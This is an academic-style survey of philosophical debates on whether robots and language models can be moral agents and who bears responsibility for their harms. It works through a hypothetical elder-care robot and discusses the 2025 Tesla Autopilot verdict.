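Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives a detailed reply. Jen Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a moral agent that has everything except phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. It keeps access consciousness, which means that its memory and reasoning can use the information it takes in. Semler argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires:

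- **Action.** Acting for reasons takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and these needn't feel like anything. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying sensation.
- **Moral concepts.** Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. A robot could likewise know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.
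- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The robot has to notice that somebody is in pain, count this against an action, and decide differently when the reasons are different.
- **Moral understanding.** Here Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it in one's own words, and applying it to a similar case.

Véliz thinks people need some sense of pleasure and pain from which to understand the kinds they haven't felt. Semler answers that such limited experience explains little. Someone who has sometimes been sad doesn't thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed to. People also know that hurting an octopus is wrong, even though they have no idea what it is like to be one.

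These cases show that a little feeling isn't enough for moral understanding, but not that moral understanding is possible without any feeling, because Mel and the people who worry about octopuses have plenty of feelings. People born unable to feel physical pain are a closer case. They can know that it is wrong to hurt others, but they too have been frightened or lonely. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. Still, she shifts the burden of proof to Véliz, who has to explain why a robot that knows everything about pain except how it feels lacks the one thing morality depends on.

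Véliz and Semler also disagree about motivation. Véliz thinks people care about morality because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that a robot could want others to do well without feeling anything, and might have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, conclude that even in humans responsibility doesn't require consciousness, though they grant that people who don't know what they are doing usually have an excuse, as the nurse with the mislabelled bottle did. Semler accepts that her argument won't convince anyone whose theory of responsibility centres on emotions. If blaming someone involves demanding that they feel guilty, as some followers of Strawson think, then a robot that can't feel guilt isn't an appropriate target of blame, however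 well it understands what it did.

### Purposes that belong to someone else

Deborah Johnson, who studies the ethics of technology, has an objection that doesn't depend on feelings. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) uses a traditional account of moral agency with five conditions and grants that a computer meets four of them. Roughly, something inside it causes it to do something, and this affects someone who can be helped or harmed. It fails the remaining condition because it has no mental states. Even if people chose to describe it as having some, she argues, it would have no "intendings to act", which come from an agent's freedom.

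On this view, when Ruth's robot rings her daughter, it carries out other people's purposes. The manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits and the daughter has paid for an alert service. Johnson doesn't consider the robot morally neutral, because people designed it to be directed at something, which gives it a kind of intentionality. She therefore calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents.

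Véliz gives a good example of a machine whose purposes come from people. Some American colleges charge high fees for diplomas that don't improve anyone's chances of getting a job. They use algorithms to find customers among people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Unlike a human recruiter, who might decide the work is wrong and resign, an algorithm like this can't consider whether it should be doing it.

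But people get their purposes from somewhere too. A carer may have learned kindness from her grandmother, and it is still her own. If a purpose can come from someone else and still be one's own, Johnson has to say what makes it so. It might be the ability to examine the purpose and give it up, which a robot could have to some degree. A language model can criticise the colleges' advertising sensibly and may refuse to write it. But its makers may have trained it to refuse, in which case the purpose behind the refusal could again be theirs.

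Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that artificial agents are normally not both responsive to reasons and autonomous. The two might conflict because engineers who want a robot to respond to good reasons have to shape its responses closely, and the responses then look like the engineers' own. If they leave the robot to develop by itself, it may not respond to good reasons at all. The simulated robots that evolved to share food are an extreme case. Nobody wrote their rule for sharing, but the researchers had decided what earned points, and the robots weren't responding to reasons.

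Brey (2014) suggests a way to recognise that machines matter morally without calling them moral agents. He studies arrangements of people and things, and calls any part with moral implications a moral factor. In Ruth's case, the factors would include the robot, its alert settings and the slippery bathroom floor. He thinks some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality but will probably still lack important features of human agents.

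### Free choice

Himma argues that to choose freely, one must at least directly cause one's own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry hasn't freely chosen his outburst. Ruffo (2012) argues in *The robot, a stranger to ethics* that a program leaves a robot no freedom either. A slave in antiquity could rebel, as Spartacus did, and was therefore responsible even when he obeyed, but a robot can't rebel against its program. If it could, Ruffo thinks, it would be a moral agent that behaved immorally, and its owners would have to scrap it. If it were free but still followed its program, nobody could tell that it was free.

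A robot's "program" can mean either its instructions, such as a rule to report falls, or whatever happens inside the machine when it runs. A robot can break its instructions while every part of it obeys the laws of physics. Ruffo's evidence for human freedom is that people without wings built aeroplanes, and that prisons exist because people break laws. People can do both without breaking the laws of physics, so if this kind of freedom is enough for people, a robot could have it too.

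Her dilemma also assumes that a disobedient robot would be immoral. Yet she says in the same paper that humans are morally obliged to disobey inappropriate or potentially harmful orders. If a nephew ordered Ruth's robot to help him empty her bank account, and the robot refused although nobody had programmed it to refuse, its disobedience would be morally right.

Compatibilists think that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as it results from the agent's own reasoning and would have been different if the reasons had been different. The drugged man fails this test, since no argument would have calmed him. Ruth's robot might pass it, and an engineer could check by changing the facts. If the daughter had been stealing from her mother, for example, the robot should perhaps have rung a nurse instead. A robot that rings the daughter whatever the facts is no freer than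 a smoke alarm. Philosophers who think that freedom requires independence from all earlier causes will say that the robot is never free, but they then have to show that humans can have that independence.

### The aim of ethics

Ruffo also argues that a robot can't achieve the goal of ethics. For Aristotle, that goal is happiness, in the sense of a good life, which people achieve by acquiring virtues and learning to judge each situation well. A robot has no life, in her words, "only a period of use". It also has no empathy. It can check whether a crying baby is hungry, dirty or in pain, but it can't understand that the baby is scared or wants its parents, and it can't offer the affection the baby needs to calm down.

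Some of Ruffo's argument is dated. A language model asked why a fed and clean baby is crying will readily suggest absent parents or a lost toy. Whether babies need real affection, or only a warm body and a soft voice, is a question for psychologists. But the example of babies isn't essential to Ruffo's main point, which is that if ethics is about how to live well, it is of no use to a thing that has no life.

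That may be true of Aristotle's ethics, but other theories give ethics a different aim. If an action is ethical because it benefits others, then what matters is how well Ruth's life goes, and a robot can improve it without having a life of its own. Ruffo opposes changing the definition of ethics to include robots, but consequence-based ethics existed long before robots did.

Ruffo also argues from Kant that an act has moral worth only if the agent intends to do its duty, and that a robot has no will and therefore no intentions. She adds that Kant connected morality with freedom, the immortality of the soul and the existence of God. A robot without a soul need not fear a final judgement, so in her view it has no reason to respect the moral law. This last step misreads Kant, who thought that an act done out of fear has no moral worth. The rest of her argument is closer to Kant, but it depends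 on whether a robot can have intentions and be free, as the arguments from intention and freedom do.

Engineers could try to answer several of these objections by giving robots feelings. Ruffo points out that robots with feelings might go mad with grief, and that they would lose what attracts people to ethical robots. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, hopes that military robots will behave better than soldiers because robots aren't prone to fear and frustration.

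### Criteria that a robot can meet

Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders don't think that a moral agent needs a mind. In a 2004 paper, they defend what they call "mind-less morality". They begin with the fact that nobody describes a system completely. People choose a level of abstraction, which is a set of things to observe. Ruth observes what her robot says and does, while an engineer can also observe its memory and the code that updates it. At a given level, Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it has three properties:

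- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state even when nothing outside prompts it.
- **Adaptability:** experience can change the rules by which the system changes its state.

If $s_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$, $x_t$ is the input it receives, and $f_t$ is the rule it follows, then

$$s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, x_t)$$

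An interactive system responds to $x$ and affects its surroundings, an autonomous one can change $s$ while $x$ stays the same, and in an adaptable one $f$ can change. Suppose the robot reminds Ruth about a tablet after 30 minutes, and after she complains, it waits 45 minutes instead. Ruth sees that the rule has changed, but the engineer sees a fixed line of code that adds 15 minutes after each complaint. The robot is therefore adaptable at Ruth's level but not at the engineer's.

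Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They compare such an agent to a search-and-rescue dog. The dog is the source of a good act when it finds a missing child, even if it thinks it is playing a game, but nobody holds it morally responsible. They use "accountability" for being the source of a moral action and reserve "responsibility" for agents with the right intentions and mental states. Himma uses the two words interchangeably, which makes the dispute look bigger than it is. People can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful artificial agent even if it feels no guilt.

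Véliz objects that a tornado also moves without human help. This shows that autonomy alone isn't enough for moral agency, but Floridi and Sanders also require adaptability, and a tornado doesn't learn from experience.

The choice of level is a bigger problem. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) reject separating computers from the people who design and use them. The level at which Ruth's robot looks most like an agent leaves out its manufacturer. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a human might also look mechanical to a scientist who could observe every neuron, and that the right level depends on what one wants to know. But if Ruth wants to know who owes her an apology, the right level has to include the manufacturer.

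The philosopher John Sullins requires more of a robot than Floridi and Sanders do. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and its behaviour must make sense only if people attribute to it an intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. The intentions and beliefs needn't be real, as long as people can't explain the behaviour without them. Sullins would call a robot that cares for the elderly a moral agent if people could understand it only by assuming that it believes it has a duty to its patients.

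People need to know enough about the robot to explain its behaviour without attributing intentions to it. The engineer can explain the phone call by an alert rule, while Ruth may need to say that the robot was worried about her. In experiments, people also judge robots differently when a story describes the robots in mental terms. A robot with a gentle voice could therefore pass Sullins's test more easily than a silent one that behaves better.

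On Asaro's continuum, Ruth's robot does more than make decisions that happen to matter morally, since it has some ethical reasoning and can learn from her complaints. To become a fully autonomous moral agent, it might also need consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to evaluate its own ethical system. Asaro's warning against recognising robots as moral agents too early fits well with a continuum, because it is harder to blame everything on a robot that is only part of the way to being blameworthy.

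### The verdicts on Ruth's robot

The accounts disagree about the same robot partly because each depends on a different fact about it.

| Account | Is Ruth's robot a moral agent? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, at Ruth's level of description | The manufacturer stops it from learning |
| Sullins | Yes, if nothing but concern for Ruth explains its conduct | An operator steers it from a call centre |
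| Asaro | Partly | It becomes able to evaluate its own ethics |
| Semler | Consciousness doesn't decide it | Tests of its moral understanding |
| Johnson | No, but it is a moral entity | It has intentions that come from its own freedom |
| Himma | No | It can choose freely and feel pride or shame |
| Véliz | No | It can feel pleasure and pain |

The third column shows some odd results. If the manufacturer stops the robot from learning as a safety measure, Floridi and Sanders would no longer count it as a moral agent, even if it acts exactly as it would have otherwise. For Véliz, a robot that began to feel pain could become blameworthy for the phone call, although observers would notice no difference.

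Floridi and Sanders are closer to Johnson than the table suggests. They agree with her that the robot belongs in a moral assessment of what happened to Ruth, and neither side would hold it responsible as if it were a person. They disagree mainly about whether to call it a moral agent. Véliz and Semler disagree about more than the term, since both use "moral agent" to mean an agent that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible.

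Parthemore and Whitby (2012) set a stricter standard than anyone in the table. Their moral agent needs a body, a place in a moral community, sophisticated concepts, awareness of itself, and a way to communicate its moral agency to others. It also has to be alive, though not necessarily in the biological sense. It must continually produce and maintain its own parts, which a robot repaired in a workshop doesn't do. They admit that people may still have to treat some machines as if they were moral agents. But it is unclear why self-repair should matter to whether the phone call was wrong, since a person on life support, whose body can't maintain itself without help, can still break a promise.

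### What language models change

Ruth's robot composes its own sentences, so Ruffo's 2012 objection that a robot only selects from responses somebody wrote in advance doesn't apply to it. It can also explain why it rang her daughter and apply that explanation to a new case. It therefore shows at least some of the abilities on Hills's list. Semler grants that some existing systems use even moral concepts appropriately, but she doesn't conclude that they possess them. A system that has a concept should be able to recombine it freely with others, and one that has a moral concept should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Ruth's robot would need to know that reading her letters is worse than laying the fork on the wrong side, even if its instructions forbid both.

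*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models aren't moral agents. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one by weighted chance, which engineers call sampling. If someone put Ruth's case to such a model 100 times, it might recommend ringing the daughter 70 times and keeping quiet 30 times. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice, and he is right, because a carer who tossed a coin wouldn't be choosing either. But an engineer can also make the model always take the most probable word. Its answer will still depend on the facts it receives, and the case for calling it a choice rests on that dependence, not on chance.

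His other, stronger objection is that responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own, and that a model has none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the related problem that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If the daughter asks whether it was right to ring her, the robot might defend the call convincingly, then apologise just as convincingly when Ruth asks an hour later why it betrayed her. A lawyer can argue both sides too, but she also has a view of her own that she is committed to.

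This seems a better reason than lack of consciousness to deny that a present-day model is a moral agent, because people can test for it. They can come back a week later and see whether the robot still stands by what it said and has acted accordingly. Engineers could also improve the robot in this respect by giving it a lasting memory and a settled set of principles. Keshet would probably still not accept it as a moral agent, since he thinks that a model's apparent intentions derive from its training data and aren't its own. This is Johnson's objection, with the writers of the training text in place of the designers.

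Other recent work explicitly sets less demanding criteria for moral agency. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that a machine can have a morality of its own if it shows moral reasoning, intentionality and reflection, all defined by what it does rather than what it experiences. It leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires consciousness. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) also proposes functional criteria for artificial moral agents in the era of language models. Such criteria suit a buyer who wants to know whether a robot will behave well, but they don't settle whether Ruth is entitled to resent it.

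Some philosophers also doubt that a machine needs feelings to have interests, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys their work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that certain AI systems may have well-being without phenomenal consciousness, and Ladak concludes that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing. If they are right, Véliz can't infer from a robot's lack of feelings that nothing is good or bad for it, and such a robot might still affect the sum of welfare. Semler's argument allows that if moral standing does require consciousness, a robot could have duties to Ruth while she had none to it.

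### Whether anyone should build them

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far people ought to involve machines in practices where we normally expect a moral agent, rather than try to settle what moral agency is. Caring for Ruth is one such practice.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had already examined six reasons people give for building such agents: that they are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public needs to be able to trust robots, that they will stop people from using robots immorally, that they will reason about morality better than humans do, and that building them will teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these good enough, and wanted commercial development to stop until machine ethicists came up with better ones.

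They reply to the claim of inevitability that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. One of their examples is Corti, a system that estimates whether someone on the phone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises a human, who makes the decision. So the spread of robots into hospitals and homes doesn't by itself mean that robots must make moral decisions.

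*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) consists of separate replies because its eight contributors agree on little except that research on artificial moral agents is worth doing. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, automating the task also gives the machine a moral role, so nobody can decide that separately. Ben Byford adds that having a machine advise a human isn't always practical, because a driverless car may have to react before its passenger has looked up.

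Ruth's case gives some support to both sides. If she falls at three in the morning and only the robot is there, it has to do something, as Fossa says. But the manufacturer could program it to ring a nurse after every fall, whatever Ruth wants. Humans would then have made the moral decision in advance, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would prefer. Ruth would lose her say, and might stop telling the robot when she falls. Such a rule also works only for events that someone can list beforehand. Adam Poulsen gives the example of an old person who needs company, a need that is much harder to turn into an alert.

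Poulsen argues that a shortage of caregivers will make such robots necessary in healthcare. He would give them limited moral freedom so that they can adapt to what each patient values, but only within situations that people have defined in advance. He wouldn't give a surgical robot even this freedom, because it could injure the patient by changing course during an operation.

The argument about preventing harm is weaker than it sounds, because a bumper that stops a robot's motors also prevents harm, without any moral reasoning. Moral reasoning helps only when avoiding one harm risks another, as when the robot may lose Ruth's trust by protecting her health.

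Much of this dispute is about robots that no one involved considers moral agents in Himma's sense. Michael and Susan Anderson, two of Poulsen's co-authors, say their machines lack the qualities that allow humans to be held morally responsible. They consider this an advantage, because they don't want machines that can choose to act unethically. Winfield, another co-author, values the research as a science of moral behaviour but is sceptical about using such robots in the real world. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have had less to object to if the researchers had called these machines "robots with ethical rules".

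Amanda Sharkey, a British researcher on robot ethics, thinks people shouldn't put robots in situations that demand moral competence, because robots don't have it. The robots that researchers call ethical work only in narrow, artificial settings, as the e-pucks did. On this view, Ruth's robot could carry her shopping and remind her to take her tablets, but it shouldn't decide who hears about her fall.

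The advice is sound for a robot that can't tell a shared secret from a cry for help. But it is hard to follow, because a situation can suddenly require moral competence. The robot may be reminding Ruth about her tablets when she says that she no longer wants to live. Keeping robots out of every place where this could happen would keep them out of most homes, and might leave Ruth alone. Sharkey could answer that a society that leaves an old woman alone at night should hire more carers, and that using a robot makes it easier to avoid hiring them.

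Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan published a defence of artificial moral agents in 2020, also in response to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, examine both papers and note that neither is explicitly based on a particular school of ethics. The choice of school matters in Ruth's case. A consequentialist might let the robot decide once it makes better decisions, on average, than a tired night nurse. An Aristotelian can object that caring for someone is partly about the character of the carer, so a better record of decisions wouldn't settle whether the robot should decide.

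Semler (2025), who defends moral agency without consciousness, argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that humans should still make certain decisions even if robots become moral agents, because a robot without consciousness differs from a human in its moral status and its emotions. She thinks this matters most for relationships and responsibility. For example, if a woman were dying and someone had to decide whether to wake her daughter, a robot might weigh the reasons perfectly well, but the daughter might still want the decision to come from someone who could be sorry if it was wrong.

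## Who is responsible for what a robot does

Suppose Ruth's care robot keeps her fall secret, as she asked, and two days later Ruth dies of a slow bleed in the brain. Her daughter will need to know who is responsible before philosophers agree on whether a robot can be a moral agent. Many roboticists would tell her that responsibility always lies with a human, never with the robot.

### Robots as tools

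The best-known statement of this view is *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), which contains the rules that the British research councils' group drafted in 2010 and put online in 2011. The group, which included Winfield, thought that Asimov had addressed his laws to the wrong audience. Robots are tools, so the humans who design and use them "must be the actual subjects of any law". The group wrote five rules for these people:

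1. Don't design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Design and operate robots to comply with the law and with people's rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Make them safe and secure.
4. Don't use the illusion of emotions and intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

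The second rule applies directly to Ruth's case. The commentary on it discusses a robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends what it learns to a hospital. Designers have to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and her right to control her own life, for example by refusing treatment. On this view, the manufacturer was responsible for deciding how much weight to give Ruth's request for secrecy.

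Under the fifth rule, the daughter could start by finding out who is responsible for the robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The group preferred to treat robots like cars, and suggested a searchable online licence that names the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. Designer and user could still share liability, for example if a design fault and the user's modifications together caused a malfunction.

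Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and member of the group, later defended the rules in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. She argued that robots made for sale should not be responsible parties under the law. She also wrote that the rules were never meant for every conceivable robot, and that they serve partly as specifications for the kind that society can easily absorb. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), she had argued that people design, make and own robots and determine their goals, so people should treat them as servants and not as persons. Her position is therefore largely about what people should build, and she could respond to an example of a robot that deserved blame by saying that its makers should have built a different one.

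This is a sensible policy for products, but the group goes further in its commentary and says that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". Sometimes no human will be, because a part can fail even when everyone who made, sold and used it was careful. Insisting that someone is to blame can also lead to blaming the wrong person. If a hospital has one nurse supervise 20 delivery robots, she may have two seconds to prevent a collision shown on a screen she isn't looking at. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly control. *EPSRC principles of robotics* (Boddington, 2016), a commentary on the rules, adds that replacing human agency with robotic agency may affect how we attribute responsibility, and that existing law and ethics may need to develop.

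### Causing harm, paying for it and deserving blame

The daughter's question about Ruth's death has at least four answers, because "responsible" can mean different things:

- **Causing the harm.** The robot's silence was one cause of Ruth's death, along with the fall and her own request.
- **Being liable to pay.** The manufacturer might owe the family damages because its robot failed to recognise signs of a head injury. The law can require this even of a company that took every reasonable care.
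- **Being blameworthy.** An engineer would deserve blame if he had known that the robot couldn't tell confusion from tiredness and had hidden this from his employer. If nobody knew or should have known, nobody may be to blame.
- **Having to prevent a recurrence.** The manufacturer has to find out whether other robots would keep the same secret, and this duty falls even on engineers who joined the company after Ruth died.

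The claim that humans are always responsible for what a robot does is most plausible when "responsible" means having to pay for harm or prevent it. The claim is false when the word means causing the harm, since robots can cause harm, and doubtful when it means deserving blame. Much of the philosophical dispute is about cases in which a machine causes serious harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

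### The responsibility gap

People normally excuse someone who could not control what happened or could not have foreseen it. A driver isn't to blame if his well-maintained brakes suddenly fail. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn give their makers and operators an excuse of this kind:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee its behaviour.
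2. The programmer of a conventional machine writes its instructions, and can in principle work out what it will do.
3. The programmer of a learning machine only sets up the learning. What the machine does later depends on its experience.
4. Its maker and its operator therefore can't predict its behaviour, even in principle.
5. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for it, and the machine can't take their place.

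Matthias thought that programmers had gradually given up control as neural networks and evolving programs replaced lists of instructions, until they were more like the creators of an organism than its controllers. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument as saying that the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

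The fourth step is too quick, because people may be able to predict how robots will behave in general without being able to predict particular acts. Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots in hospitals, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone on any day. The company can expect an injury about every ten days. It can't predict which robot will hit which patient, but it knows that injuries will happen. If a cheap beeper would halve the number of injuries and the company leaves it out, it can't excuse itself by saying that its robots are unpredictable. Matthias's argument works better for a robot that does something nobody had reason to expect, after sensible testing and honest warnings.

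The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. He imagined a pilotless aircraft that decides for itself to bomb enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. This would be a war crime if a human did it, and Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths in it. He considered the possible candidates:

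- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft also learns, its choices come partly from its own experience, and blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
- **The commander** ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it.
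- **The machine** can't be a proper object of punishment, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. But this conclusion partly undermines his argument for it. If using the aircraft is wrong, an officer who uses it anyway deserves blame for doing so, even if the aircraft selected the target. Similarly, a man who releases a hungry tiger into a village is to blame if it kills someone, even though he didn't choose the victim.

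Sparrow can reply that recklessly sending out a dangerous machine is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing men who are surrendering, so blame for recklessness leaves out the guilt of choosing to kill them. But if the aircraft has no mind, nobody made that choice, and there is no blame to assign beyond the blame for recklessness. If the aircraft did choose, in the sense that matters for guilt, it is no longer clear that it should escape blame. Sparrow therefore needs a machine independent enough to relieve the officer of blame but not independent enough to be guilty itself. He thought that some machines could fall in between, like child soldiers, who act for themselves but aren't fully responsible.

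### Sharing, accepting and denying responsibility

One way to close the gap is to consider everyone involved together. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that today's automated cars and weapons act together with humans who set their goals, supervise them and can switch them off, so the humans remain in charge of a joint effort. This description fits most hospitals, where a manager chose the robot's speed, a technician maintains the robot, and the manufacturer updates its software.

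Blame has no fixed total, unlike damages, which have to add up to 100 per cent of the loss. If two porters each see a robot heading for a patient and do nothing, neither can claim to be only half to blame because the other was there. If 200 engineers each made a small and reasonable decision, and the decisions together made the robot dangerous, there may be no individual who did anything bad enough to be blamed, though the company may still have been at fault for not checking how the parts fitted together.

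Another reply is that somebody can accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A hospital director could do the same for the hospital's robots. But agreeing to take the punishment doesn't make someone guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence for burglary isn't guilty of the burglary. The proposal works better as a way of compensating victims and preventing harm. A director who will lose her job if a robot injures someone has a strong reason to test it first, and patients know whom to complain to.

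Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our ways of holding others responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with new technology. People can demand explanations, ask for changes and impose sanctions without first finding one person who controlled everything. Similarly, a hospital can't predict every mistake a new nurse will make, but it often has to pay for those she makes through carelessness at work.

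This comparison shows that someone can still pay for the harm when a robot's behaviour is unpredictable. It is less helpful for deciding blame, because the careless nurse is still to blame after the hospital pays, whereas there may be nobody to blame for what a robot does. But we don't always need someone to blame. When a healthy tree falls on a car in a storm, the car owner's insurer may pay even though nobody is at fault.

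### A fatal crash in Key Largo

A recent American case shows how a court can deal with harm involving an automated machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

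The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists facts that count against both the driver, McGee, and the manufacturer. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on the road, but McGee overrode it with the accelerator and was driving at 62. He had owned the car for three months and had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot. He admitted that stopping at signs was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

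Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Tesla's manual described the steering function as only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still turn it on on a two-lane county road with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

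In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It set the compensation at 59 million dollars for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and at 70 million for Angulo. If $D$ is the compensation and $p$ is a party's percentage of fault, that party's part is $pD$:

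| Millions of dollars | Parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation set by the jury | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| McGee's 67 per cent | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |

Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share, because under Florida's statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), the court enters judgment against each party according to its own percentage of fault. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

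The jury also ordered Tesla to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla therefore owes about 243 million of the 329 million dollars awarded. Its share of the total, 74 per cent, is larger than its 33 per cent share of the fault because only the compensation is divided according to fault.

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that punishing makers of new safety features would discourage their development. It also argued that if punitive damages were allowed, Florida law capped them at three times the compensation Tesla owed. That would limit punitive damages to about 128 million dollars and Tesla's total to about 170 million. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge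 Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September 2026, the victims' side defended the verdict there, saying that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw the verdict out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the percentages could still lose their legal force.

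### Why the car received no share

The jury assigned all the fault to McGee and Tesla. It could not have assigned any to the car, because Florida's statute covers the fault of "parties" and "persons", and the law doesn't count a car as either. A defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, but has to identify that person and prove that they were at fault. Tesla could do this for another driver but not for Autopilot.

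The verdict does show that a court can divide an entire loss among humans and companies even when a machine was steering. If it survives, it is a counterexample to the claim that automation must leave victims with nobody to sue. It is weaker evidence against Matthias, who was writing about behaviour that nobody could predict. The plaintiffs complained about things Tesla could easily have known, such as where the car allowed drivers to use Autopilot and how it monitored their attention. Another lapse by McGee was also predictable after 23 strikeouts.

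We also can't learn much about moral agency from the zero share. Under the same statute, a jury would assign zero even to a conscious robot that fully understood right and wrong, unless the law already recognized it as a person. Autopilot would be a poor candidate for blame under almost any theory, because it can steer but can't discuss whether it should.

### Electronic persons and defective products

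Legislators could make a robot a legal person. Legal personhood means that something can have rights or duties in law, and it doesn't require a mind. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought the idea rested on an overestimate of what robots could do. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that artificial intelligence systems did not need legal personality.

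The main practical objection to making robots legal persons is that the people they injure could go uncompensated. Suppose a robot is a legal person with 1,000 euros in its account and injures a patient whose losses come to 50,000. If only the robot is liable, the patient is left with 49,000 euros in losses and the manufacturer pays nothing. Bryson and two lawyers warned in 2017 that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability. A law could require each robot to carry insurance, but the owner or manufacturer would have to pay the premium. Compulsory insurance for owners, combined with a register, would protect the patient just as well without making the robot a person.

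The European Union chose to extend ordinary product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including artificial intelligence, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anybody was careless. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

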